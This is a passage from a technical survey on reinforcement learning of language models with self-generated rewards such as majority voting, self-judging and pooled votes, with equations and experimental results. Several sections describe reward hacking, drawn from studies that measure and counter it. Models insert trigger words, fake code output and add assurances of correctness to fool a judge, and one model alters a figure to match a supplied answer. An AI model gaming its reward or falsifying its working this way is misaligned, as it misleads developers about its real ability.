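4. In terms of probabilities, this gives

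   d*p*/d*t* = *p*²[(1 − *p*)² + *s*]

   where *t* here stands for training time and *s* is the sum of the squared probabilities of the other answers.
5. The right-hand side is positive whenever *p* is between 0 and 1. So *p* keeps rising, and it can only level off at 1.

The equation does not depend on which answer is correct. If the model initially gives Danny's 12 with a probability of 0.625 and the 3 otherwise, *p* rises at a rate of 0.11 per unit of training time at first and 0.016 once it reaches 0.9. The last few 3s slowly disappear. The frequency reward has the same tendency, because the most common answer always has an above-average frequency.

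The proof leaves out several things that matter in practice, including the penalty that many training methods impose for moving away from the starting model. It also assumes that the most likely answer always wins the vote. With only eight samples and the probabilities above, the 3s would win about 14% of the time and tie about 21%, so an occasional group would move the model toward the correct answer.

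The biggest simplification is that each problem has its own scores. If that were true, training could never raise accuracy above the share of problems on which the most likely answer is already right. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the majority answer was wrong on 25.85% of MATH-500 and 73.33% of the 2024 AIME problems, which would put the ceilings at about 74% and 27%. A real network uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on one problem can change the majority answer to another from wrong to right, or from right to wrong. Shared parameters also let a network learn to give every problem the same answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model that always answered 0 would win every vote and earn the full reward.

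Counting correct rewards can make majority voting look better than it is. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. This happens because most wrong answers don't match a wrong majority, so they correctly earn nothing. But suppose Danny's eight answers are two 12s, one 3, which is correct, and five other wrong answers, all different. Five of the eight rewards are correct, yet training makes only the 12s more likely. Whenever the majority is wrong, the true positive rate on that problem is zero and the gap is negative.

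### Unequal error rates

A judge's two kinds of error don't usually occur at the same rate. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does to training with GRPO. In the simplest version of their theory, a model gives a wrong answer to a problem with probability *w*, and the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right or wrong. Then

d*w*/d*t* = −*k* × (reward gap / σ) × *w*²(1 − *w*)²

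where *k* is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Wrong answers die out if the gap is positive and take over if it is negative. If the gap is zero, training drifts without direction. A smaller positive gap slows learning but doesn't change where it ends.

Under the equation, the model also has to find the right answer sometimes in order to improve. If *w* is 1, it stays there, since there is no right answer to reinforce. Progress is fastest when the model gets a problem right about half the time. If training penalises distance from the starting model, it settles on a compromise between earning reward and staying close to that model. Accuracy then ends up higher than at the start if the gap is positive and lower if it is negative. With this penalty, errors in the reward do lower the final accuracy.

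Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Python programming, using Qwen2.5-3B and about 10,000 problems. They checked each program with unit tests, then flipped some of the results at random. Each figure below is an average of five training runs. The false negative rate is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, or 1 − *t*. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems.

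| Reward gap | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Results change sharply when the gap falls below zero. Training with a judge only slightly worse than chance destroyed the model's ability to write working programs. The runs were too short to show whether all positive gaps would eventually lead to the same accuracy.

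The two rows with a gap of 0.3 suggest that accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting right ones. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formulas for the late stage of training, but those formulas predict the reverse, with faster progress when the judge rejects no right answers. The early stage explains the result better. On a problem that the model gets right one time in eight, a judge that makes only false rejections gives few rewards, all of them for right answers, and σ is 0.19. If the judge makes only false acceptances, σ is 0.44. Dividing the gap of 0.3 by σ gives 1.58 in the first case and 0.68 in the second.

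The evidence for this difference is mixed. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied the rates of false negatives and false positives on another programming task. The best average reward during training was 0.896 with 50% false negatives and 5% false positives, and 0.878 with the rates swapped. According to the paper, this comparison can't establish which error is worse in general. The figures also come from runs with a single random seed.

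### When the model can trigger the judge's mistakes

The guarantee from a positive gap depends on the theory's assumption that the judge accepts every wrong answer at the same rate. Suppose the judge accepts Danny's three 3s 80% of the time and four of the five wrong answers 10% of the time, but always accepts the fifth wrong answer because of a phrase it contains.

The false positive rate is (4 × 0.1 + 1) / 5 = 28%, so the gap between the true and false positive rates is still large, at 0.52. The average reward is 0.475. Each correct answer of 3 has an advantage of +0.325, but the wrong answer with the phrase has +0.525. Training therefore raises the probability of the wrong answer faster, and the false positive rate rises as that answer becomes more common. If this continues, the model ends up giving whichever answer the judge accepts most often.

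Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced this effect on purpose in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and built specific faults into an otherwise perfect checker. When the checker rejected right answers written in a particular format, the models learned to avoid that format and reached close to normal accuracy. Moderate random errors also only delayed learning.

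Faults that made the checker accept wrong answers did lasting damage to training. In one test, the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one. By about step 50 it accepted nearly everything, so the rewards within each group were nearly identical and progress stalled. In another test, it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The models learned to open with that word, and accuracy levelled off lower than normal, though their arithmetic was still mostly sound.

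Gupta and Joshi report that when the trigger was "python", final accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with the perfect checker. Besides inserting the word, the models wrote code they could not run and made up its output. Few answers contained the trigger before training, so an audit at that point would have found a low false positive rate and a large positive gap.

A self-judge is likely to have faults of this second kind. Tu and colleagues found that coherent working leads judges to accept wrong answers, and a model can learn to produce coherent working. A self-judge's false positive rate can therefore rise during training above the value measured beforehand.

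Errors scattered at random over problems do far less harm. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed all the rewards on 40% of the training problems, so that the gap was −1 on those problems and +1 on the rest. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were correct. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so the correct rewards seem to have outweighed the smaller number of reversed ones. Models differ in how much error they tolerate, however, and Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on only 30% of the problems.

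A self-judge's errors follow the model's usual mistakes rather than occurring at random. The experiment in the survey closest to this case replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

Even the larger loss is smaller than one would expect when no right answer ever earns a reward. However, results on public benchmarks may be a poor test of the theory. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which have a gap of zero, raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause, but the model may have already seen the problems.

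### Injecting errors into arithmetic

In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of familiar benchmarks by generating 375,000 new arithmetic problems. Each has one to three operations (addition, subtraction, whole-number division or remainder) on whole numbers of two to six digits. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which initially got 41.5% of its sampled answers right. Training with random rewards did not improve the model on these problems and sometimes made it worse, as expected with a gap of zero.

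The researchers use three measures of what can go wrong with a self-generated reward. The names below are simplified.

**Noise** is the average distance between the reward an answer gets and the reward the answer key would give it. In Danny's group, the judge's rewards are on average 0.9 too high for the five answers of 12 and 0.6 too low for the three answers of 3, so the noise is (5 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.6) / 8 = 0.79. Majority voting gets all eight rewards wrong, so its noise is 1, and the frequency reward has a noise of 0.625.

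**Self-feedback** is 1 minus the average distance between an answer's reward and the reward that the model's own samples would give it. It is 1 by construction for majority voting and the frequency reward if one model supplies all the samples. A high value helps when the model's usual answer is right and hurts when it is wrong.

**Skew** measures which way the errors lean:

skew = (reward withheld from right answers / reward given to wrong answers) − (number of right answers / number of wrong answers)

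Danny's judge withholds 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 units of reward from the right answers and gives 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 to the wrong ones. The skew is 1.8/4.5 − 3/5 = −0.2, which is negative because the judge errs more by accepting wrong answers than by rejecting right ones. The majority vote has a skew of zero here because it gets both kinds of answer completely wrong.

The skew also depends on how accurate the solver is. With the same error rates but 90% of the answers right, it would be −3 instead of −0.2. Tan and colleagues report that self-generated rewards drift towards over-rewarding during training, but this measure can drift just because the model gets more answers right.

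The main experiment started with answer-key rewards and damaged them in three controlled ways. Flipping rewards at random set the noise, changing the balance between false acceptances and false rejections set the skew, and tying rewards to the model's current answers set the self-feedback. More noise slowed learning and lowered final accuracy, and training collapsed when noise passed a certain level. More self-feedback strengthened the push towards the model's usual answer in either direction.

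With the noise held constant, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than withholding reward from right ones. Tan and colleagues explain that withholding reward weakens the push towards right answers, while an undeserved reward can give a wrong answer a positive advantage.

Part of this result also follows from holding the noise constant. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge makes five mistakes. If all five are false acceptances, the judge accepts every right answer and half of the ten wrong ones, so the gap between the two acceptance rates is 0.5. If all five are false rejections, it rejects only five of the 90 right answers and the gap is 0.94. The same number of errors reduces the gap more when they fall on the smaller group. False rejections would therefore reduce it more while the model is wrong more than half the time, as it was at the start.

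Another experiment used errors that arose naturally. The researchers trained the model on arithmetic with rewards set by majority vote, and used the answer key to correct some of those rewards during training.

| Errors corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of false positives | 66.6% |
| 30% of false positives | 75.4% |
| 50% of false positives | 83.1% |
| All false positives | 96.0% |
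| All false negatives | 74.8% |

Correcting 30% of the undeserved rewards helped about as much as restoring every reward that right answers had missed. Undeserved rewards are more common than missed ones because a wrong majority by definition outnumbers the right answers. But this difference in number alone can't easily explain the 96.0%.

Majority voting makes mistakes only on problems where the majority is wrong. If the researchers correct all the false positives in Danny's group, the 12s no longer earn a reward and the 3s still don't, so training skips the problem. The model that reached 96.0% therefore learned only from problems on which its majority answer was already right. It did about as well as a model trained with the full answer key, which reached 93.2% in the main comparison. Presumably what it learned carried over to other problems, until the majority was right on nearly all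 of them.

Correcting only the false negatives gives both the 12s and the 3s a reward of 1. In Danny's group, every answer then gets the same reward, so there is again no signal. But if the group contains any other wrong answers, the 12s stay above the average reward, and training still teaches the common mistake alongside the right answer. This suggests that developers are better off with a judge that gives no signal on doubtful problems than with one that rewards generously.

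The arithmetic runs also match the prediction of the majority-vote proposition. The table shows the model's average accuracy over 16 samples per problem and the share of problems on which at least one sample was right.

| Reward used in training | Average accuracy | At least one of 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.5% | 89.2% |
| Answer key | 93.2% | 95.5% |
| Majority vote | 57.4% | 60.2% |
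| Frequency | 56.9% | 62.6% |
| Model's own verdict | 48.3% | 70.6% |

After majority-vote training, the two figures are almost equal, which means the model gives the same answer nearly every time. Average accuracy went up, but on more than a quarter of the problems the model now never finds the right answer, which it found at least occasionally before training.

Synthetic arithmetic is good for testing cause and effect because the researchers know the right answer to every problem, can change one kind of error at a time, and don't have to worry that the model remembers the test. The experiments can therefore show that a certain pattern of errors is enough to slow or ruin training.

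These experiments can't show how often a larger model makes those errors when it judges its own proofs or competition solutions. A 1.5-billion-parameter model makes many mistakes in long sums, where a current reasoning model would make few. The injected errors also lack the persuasive wording that affects real judges. The direction of the effects probably carries over to other models, but the percentages and the point of collapse probably don't.

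### Pooling the reward over several models

The remedy that Tan and colleagues propose is to base the reward on the answers of several models, so that no model rewards itself alone. They start with two copies of the same model and train each on a different part of the problems. For each problem, the method works roughly like this:

1. Both copies sample eight answers, and the researchers average the two sets of frequencies. Say one copy gives Danny's 12 five times and the 3 three times, while the other gives the 12 twice and the 3 six times. The 3 now leads with 9 of 16.
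2. Each answer's reward is a mixture of a majority-vote reward and a frequency reward. The more confident the two copies are in the leading answer, the more the majority vote counts. If the confidence is simply 9/16, a 3 earns 0.81 and a 12 earns 0.19. (The full method also adjusts for the probabilities of the tokens in each solution.)
3. Training uses fewer of the leading answer's samples when confidence is low. This limits the damage when the leader is wrong.
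4. After training, the researchers merge the copies into one model, so using it costs no more than using the original.

The main test trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and averaged its accuracy over six competition-style benchmarks. The model started at 25.7%. Pooling raised it to 37.5%, compared with 35.3% for the best of the other self-rewarding methods and 38.9% for training with the answer key. The paper describes pooling as 6.2% better than the best rival and 3.6% below the answer key, but these are relative differences, equal to 2.2 and 1.4 percentage points. The model's own verdict was the only reward that lowered accuracy, which fell to 13.4%. The next section discusses this kind of collapse.

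The result is weaker on the arithmetic problems, which the model can't have seen before. The best version used four copies and reached 71.5%, above the best rival's 60.4% but below the 93.2% reached with the answer key. Pooling recovered about 58% of the improvement that the answer key gave, against 89% on the competition benchmarks. It recovered a larger share with Llama 3.2 3B, which rose from 30.7% to 63.9% on arithmetic, compared with 70.2% with the answer key.

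Most of the benefit comes from having several models. On arithmetic with Qwen, replacing one model's majority vote with a vote pooled across several models raised accuracy from 57.4% to 67.6%. Mixing in the frequency reward added two points, and choosing which samples to train on added about two more. Holding two copies takes roughly twice the memory, but training needs slightly less computation because it uses fewer samples.

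Pooling helps only to the extent that the copies make different mistakes. If both copies usually answer 12, pooling still rewards 12. In the main test, the pooled majority started out 0.5 percentage points more accurate than the average copy. The advantage grew to 4.9 points partway through training, then shrank to 2.1 by the end. Adding more copies made little difference on the competition benchmarks, where four copies scored 37.6% and eight scored 37.2% with the same total number of samples.

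## Training runs rewarded by the model's own verdict

In the main test by Tan and colleagues, the model's own verdict was the only reward that lowered accuracy. Rentschler and Roberts used the same kind of reward on GSM8K, and accuracy tripled before it collapsed. They also compared these runs with runs rewarded using an answer key, and tried several remedies for the collapse.

### A rise to 90%, then a collapse

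In the main runs, Qwen3-4B-Base judged its own solutions with its current parameters, so the judge changed along with the solver. Accuracy started near 30% and passed 90% after a short run. Across six trials, it stayed close to the accuracy of runs rewarded using an answer key.

Rentschler and Roberts then kept training long after accuracy had levelled off. The reward kept rising, but accuracy fell sharply. The solutions became formulaic, with assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer" and many repetitions of the final answer. Rentschler and Roberts compare the judge's weakness to acquiescence bias, survey respondents' tendency to agree with whatever statement they read.

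Using a frozen copy of the model from before training as the judge gave much the same accuracy as using the live judge, even though a live judge could become more lenient as the solver changes. Freezing the judge doesn't prevent reward hacking either, because the solver can still learn to exploit a fixed judge's weaknesses. With frozen copies of two other small models, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma 3 4B, as judges, accuracy peaked and then declined.

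### Averaging judges, or showing them a few answers

Rentschler and Roberts averaged the rewards from four judges, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The judges were the live model and frozen copies of Llama 3.2 3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral Nemo. Averaging was meant to help because a solution that exploits one judge's weaknesses might not exploit the others'. It made the reward curve smoother, but the model found formulaic solutions that most of the judges accepted.

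Pooling did help Tan and colleagues, probably because they pooled final answers rather than judges' opinions of a text. If a solution includes an assurance that its answer, 12, is correct, that may persuade four judges at once, but it doesn't increase the number of solutions that arrive at 12.

The remedy that worked was to show the judge the true answer in a small fraction of the prompts. Accuracy stayed stable through the long run when 10% of the prompts included the answer, and declined slightly when only 1% did. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so 1% is roughly 75 answers.

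It is surprising that so few answers are enough, because the judge can still be fooled on the other 99% of prompts. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's idea of correctness. A simpler explanation may be that the reward is the logarithm of the judge's YES probability, which differs little between two high probabilities but greatly between a high one and a low one. Suppose that late in training the judge gives a YES probability of 99% to a 3 from Danny's group and 99.9% to a formulaic 12. The rewards are −0.010 and −0.001, so the 12 is ahead by only 0.009. If the judge is shown that the answer is 3, it might give the 12 a YES probability of 1%. The reward for the 12 is then −4.6, and the 3 is ahead by about 4.6, some 500 times the earlier difference.

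Standard GRPO would remove most of this contrast by dividing by the standard deviation within each group. Rentschler and Roberts omitted that step, so one prompt with a known answer could outweigh a hundred without one. If this explanation is right, having known answers for 1% of prompts might not be enough for a developer who uses the standard method or a yes-or-no reward.

The question the judge is asked also matters. In another experiment, the solver's prompt included the true answer during training and a random, usually wrong one during testing. Models trained with the answer key, or with the question "Is the answer correct?", learned to rely on the supplied answer. One model correctly added up a program's downloads and got 366, then changed one monthly figure to 300 so that the total would match the supplied answer of 540.

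A third model's reward depended instead on whether it judged that the solution led logically from the problem to an answer, even one that didn't match the supplied answer. That model solved over 80% of the problems despite the misleading answers in its prompts. Checking the final answer can't distinguish a derivation from a rationalisation, so the model learned something from its self-judged reward that it couldn't have learned from an answer key.

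### How much of the rise is better mathematics?

The starting accuracy of 30% understates what the model could do. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-4B-Base scores 87.8% on GSM8K when the prompt contains four worked examples.

Rentschler and Roberts gave no examples and scored answers strictly. The answer had to be a single integer in a box, and the extraction rule, as printed, finds no answer if the model keeps writing on a new line after the box. Base models often do this because they are trained to continue text, not to stop after an answer.

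Suppose the model solves 88% of the problems but gives only about a third of its answers in a form the rule can read. It scores roughly 30%. If training teaches it to box the answer and stop, its score rises to 88% without its getting better at arithmetic.

The self-judged reward could easily teach this. The judge is shown the extracted answer and told that an answer is incorrect if formatting makes it impossible to find, so it can reject a badly presented solution without checking any calculations. The choice of judge affected accuracy less than the choice of solver, which Rentschler and Roberts take as a sign that checking is easier than solving. Judging by format would also explain the result, because looking for a boxed answer is easier than checking the mathematics.

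The 87.8% is the fairer baseline, though not an exact one, since worked examples also show a model how to set out its reasoning. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that when researchers credit training with better reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model with examples in its prompt, which needs no extra training. By that standard, the self-judged runs gained a few points rather than 60. The answer-key runs gained little more, so the closeness of the two curves is weak evidence that the judge could recognise right answers.

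A direct test of another small model also suggests caution. *Confidence as a Reward* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ten solutions to each problem, only one of them right, and ranked them by the model's yes-or-no probabilities. The right solution came first in 16.6% of cases, against 10% for guessing. Ranking by the model's confidence in the tokens of the final answer raised this to 27.1%. The test is harder than judging GSM8K, because the problems come from MATH500 and the right solution has to beat nine others, written by various other models. But it compares answers to the same problem, and rewards based on such weak judgements would probably improve little beyond presentation.

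A control run that rewarded any solution ending in a boxed integer would show how much of the rise came from presentation. Rentschler and Roberts did not run one, but other researchers have run similar controls on other models.

### Rewards for format and length

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained six models with GRPO on about 17,000 problems. One reward gave a score of 1 for any properly formatted mathematical answer, right or wrong, and 0 otherwise. Another added a length bonus, which was highest when the solution took up half the available space. The table shows average accuracy on MATH500 and two sets of competition problems. The last column is calculated from the others.

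| Model | Before training | Answer key | Format only | Format and length | Share of the answer-key gain from format only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 27.1% | 43.1% | 41.0% | 43.5% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 36.6% | 53.0% | 51.6% | 56.8% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 56.2% | 64.5% | 62.6% | 62.7% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (with extra mathematics training) | 18.7% | 38.7% | 30.4% | 35.7% | 59% |
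| DeepSeekMath 7B | 0.3% | 13.1% | 13.2% | 13.7% | 101% |
| Mathstral 7B | 23.6% | 32.9% | 27.7% | 31.8% | 44% |

For the 7B Qwen model, the format-only run improved about as much as the answer-key run for about 15 steps, which produced roughly 85% of the total improvement. The format-only run then barely improved, even after 100 steps. If a short run matches an answer-key run, the model may therefore have learned only how to format its answers.

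The 7B model did better when rewarded for format and length than when rewarded for matching the answer key. The 3.8-point lead is weak evidence, though, because 2.2 of those points come from two extra right answers on one of the three tests, which has only 30 problems. Llama and Mathstral clearly did better with the answer-key reward than with a reward for format alone.

### Random and incorrect rewards

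Some models improve even when the reward has no useful connection with the answer. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, rewarding incorrect answers raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding format raised it by 13.8 points.

Most of these gains appear only on certain models and tests. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved little or got worse. They also note that Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the model.

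One of several proposed explanations, given in the later version of *Spurious Rewards*, is clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, but a token at 90% can rise toward 100% without reaching the limit. Random updates would then tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most. For Qwen, that includes writing its reasoning as code, which is associated with higher accuracy. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* puts the share of answers that use code at about 65% before training and over 90% after.

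Memorization is another possible explanation. Gupta and Joshi report that, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with such rewards switches Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the role of clipping and argues that strong models suffer less from random rewards because they produce fewer wrong answers to be rewarded by chance.

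The most recent evidence rules out memory as the whole explanation. Mao, Yu and colleagues (*Probe with Participation Trophies*, 2026) trained OLMo 2 7B on newly generated word problems, starting from versions saved at different points in its original training. From the version saved at the end of the main stage, random rewards added 4.3 points to accuracy on average, and rewards based on the answer key added 79.5. From a version saved slightly later, after the developers had begun to add more specialised data, random rewards raised average accuracy from 13.5% to about 40%.

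The eight runs behind that average varied a lot by chance. Four ended between 59% and 77.5%, and the others stayed far lower. Across the 12 versions from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. Tan and colleagues found no benefit from random rewards on new arithmetic problems, but they may just have started from a model that random rewards don't improve.

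In one of these experiments, Mao and colleagues replaced all the training problems with strings of random tokens but kept the instruction to solve the problem, show the reasoning and put the final answer on a marked line. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Mao and colleagues think training may help the model use abilities it already has, or may only teach it a more reliable way of producing text.

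Given these results, a rise in accuracy is weak evidence for a self-judged reward unless it exceeds the rise from a reward that ignores correctness. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) includes such a control in its runs on general instructions. The reward was the probability that a second model assigned to each response. Even when the second model had random parameters, the trained model beat the original in 55.8% of comparisons. Every real second model gave more than 59.2%, and only the difference between these figures can reflect information in the reward.

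### Other runs without an answer key

*Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) reports training on mathematics without an answer key, using a frozen copy of the solver as the judge. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) also reports training without an answer key, and compares self-judgement, majority voting and several measures of confidence.

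*When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (Zhang, Cheng and Chu, 2026) rewarded short solutions and low entropy. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens, so it is low when the model is confident.

Two of the studies use Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the solver can reach 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 with (7 × 3) − 2. In the table, "DAPO" refers to a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems.

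| Reward | Model and problems | Result | Compared with the answer key | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-judged (Simonds and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | Up about 20% | Similar gain | With three of four judge prompts |
| Self-judged (Simonds and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 7B, 9,000 generated integrals | 43% on a university contest, an 8% improvement | Not compared | None, but progress stopped |
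| Self-judged (He and colleagues) | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B base models, 4,000 Countdown puzzles | Higher than with an entropy reward | Compared, but no figures given | None |
| Majority vote (He and colleagues) | Qwen3 1.7B base model, DAPO | Early rise, then decline | Equal or better at first, worse later | Always, by about 1,000 steps |
| Low total entropy (Zhang and colleagues) | Qwen3 8B, DAPO | 41.0% → 60.7% at its peak | 62.6% | Always |
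| Short solutions (Zhang and colleagues) | Qwen3 8B, DAPO | 41.0% → 63.1% at its peak | 62.6% | Always |

In the Countdown runs by Simonds and colleagues, the judge received only the text inside the answer tags, so the solver couldn't surround its answer with reassuring commentary. With three of the four prompts, the solver still learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. The solver didn't learn to do this with the fourth prompt, which was the most explicit about what to check. The researchers had repeatedly revised their prompts to reduce false acceptances, which requires a way to identify them. A short program can do that in Countdown, but in many of the areas where developers would want self-judged rewards, there is no way to do it.

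On simple integrals, the judge's false positive and false negative rates were both about 10%, a reward gap of roughly 0.8, and accuracy improved as the theory predicts. The false positive rate rose slowly during training, although extraction failures may have inflated it. Extraction failures also lowered the starting score, and Simonds and colleagues put the model's true starting accuracy at 54%.

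The majority-vote runs by He and colleagues use TTRL, a method Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025. Shafayat and colleagues examined its tendency towards reward hacking the same year. He and colleagues varied the temperature, the batch size, the number of samples and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Nearly every setting ended in decline, and the most stable combination lasted about four passes through the data. The majority-vote proposition predicts this outcome for a model whose usual answers are often wrong.

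The four confidence rewards in the same study failed in different ways. Rewarding the total probability of a solution made solutions very short, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Two rewards based on average entropy led to repetition, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict and lowers the average. With the fourth, which compares the model's probabilities with an even spread over all tokens, performance declined slowly, as it did with majority voting.

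Zhang and colleagues' results look better than those from training rewarded with an answer key, but the way they chose when to stop training helps to explain this. Every run eventually collapsed, so they stopped each one at its best accuracy on a validation set. Although the rewards used no labels, measuring that accuracy required an answer key.

The success of the length penalty also needs explaining, because the penalty is the same for right and wrong answers of equal length. Before training, Qwen3 8B averaged 41.0% on the six tests, slightly below the 42.7% of the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B. The larger model is certainly better at mathematics, so something else probably lowered its score, most likely the limit on response length, which cuts off long reasoning before it reaches an answer. A reward for short solutions would teach the model to finish within the limit. The answer-key reward also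 teaches this, but less directly.

### Why some runs last longer

How well this training works depends heavily on the starting model. He et al. ran majority-vote training on two versions each of a small Qwen model and Llama 3.1 8B. The plain Llama model collapsed within 40 steps and the plain Qwen model within 200. A Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. Zhang et al. found the same divide between starting models, and all of their rewards made Llama 3.1 8B worse from the start. Training that model with rewards based on the answer key raised its score only from 24.9% to 26.4%.

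He and colleagues suggest testing a model by how long it takes to collapse, measured as the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards are correct. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from later training with an answer key, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. The test as defined needs an answer key, because the rewards have to be compared with correct ones, although the researchers say it needs none.

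The outcome also depends on the task. In He and colleagues' Countdown runs, the share of correct rewards dropped at around step 200, as the model began to exploit the judge, then recovered and settled above 50%. True accuracy kept rising. The judge only has to evaluate one line of arithmetic, so even a small model can do it fairly well. The base model succeeded with only one of two judge prompts, while the version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both and rose from just over 60% to over 80%. Results on a puzzle this easy to check are weak evidence of how such training would go on competition problems or proofs.

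Small training sets also prevented collapse. Models trained with majority voting on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. He et al. think a model can memorise its answers to a few problems without changing how it handles others.

He and colleagues then chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers matched the key, yet accuracy on two competition tests improved. Right answers to the training problems can't have caused the improvement, because they were almost never rewarded. Presentation is again a plausible explanation, and He and colleagues cite work that attributes early gains to learning the output format.

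These rewards correct few mistakes. He et al. trained the model separately on each of 25 problems from MATH500, rewarding low entropy. The greedy answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in the answer it already gave.

### Warning signs in training curves

The clearest sign of collapse is a reward that keeps rising while accuracy on held-out problems falls. Detecting this requires only a small set of problems with known answers that the model never trains on. With 200 problems and an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way, much smaller than the collapses described here. Developers can also use these problems to decide when to stop training. Rentschler and Roberts caution that stopping early avoids the collapse but does not remove the underlying weakness.

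The developer can also use those problems to get an earlier warning, by tracking how often the judge accepts wrong answers. In the integration runs by Simonds and colleagues, that rate was already rising while accuracy was still improving. Overall agreement between the judge and the answer key is less useful, because it tends to rise with the solver's accuracy.

Shrinking variety in a model's answers can be a warning sign, and a developer can detect it without an answer key by tracking entropy or the share of sampled answers to each problem that agree. In experiments by He and colleagues, entropy fell faster with majority voting than with the answer key. Some decline is normal, because a model that is learning the right answers also becomes more consistent. Their run on 32 problems reached nearly complete agreement without collapsing. Agreement is more worrying when it spreads to hard problems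 on which the model's answers used to differ, or when many unrelated problems start to get the same answer.

Changes in the model's solutions can reveal which weakness in the reward it is exploiting. Solutions that suddenly become very short suggest a reward that favours brevity, and repeated phrases suggest one that favours predictable text. With a self-judged reward, the typical signs are assurances of correctness, a final answer that appears before the working, and repeated statements of the same answer. A developer can delete such phrases from a sample of solutions and ask the judge for new verdicts. If the rewards drop although the calculations are unchanged, part of the original reward came from the wording.

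## Training the judge and adding outside checks

A developer can reduce the damage from self-judged rewards by supplying a few known answers or by pooling the answers of several models. Researchers have also tried to improve the judge itself or to limit the rewards it can give. All these remedies need information from outside the model, such as answer keys, human grades or a program that checks proofs.

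### One model that solves and judges

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, trained two small models to solve problems and judge their own solutions in the same run. A solution earns the usual answer-key reward and is then stored. Later the model gets the problem and the solution back, checks the steps and ends with a verdict of "Yes" or "No". In the simplest version, a verdict earns 1 if it agrees with the answer key and 0 otherwise, so approving a wrong solution earns nothing.

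This reward works less well as the solver improves. If the model solves a problem in seven of eight attempts, a judge that always says yes earns seven eighths of the maximum. Zhang and colleagues therefore give more weight to the rarer verdict. If a share *c* of the answers to a problem is right, a correct "Yes" earns 2(1 − *c*) and a correct "No" earns 2*c*. With *t* and *f* as the judge's true and false positive rates on that problem, its average reward is

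2*c*(1 − *c*)(1 + *t* − *f*)

The judge's reward therefore rises with the reward gap, *t* − *f*. In Danny's group of three 3s and five 12s, a correct "Yes" earns 1.25 and a correct "No" earns 0.75. A judge that always answers "Yes" or always answers "No" averages 0.47, while a perfect judge averages 0.94.

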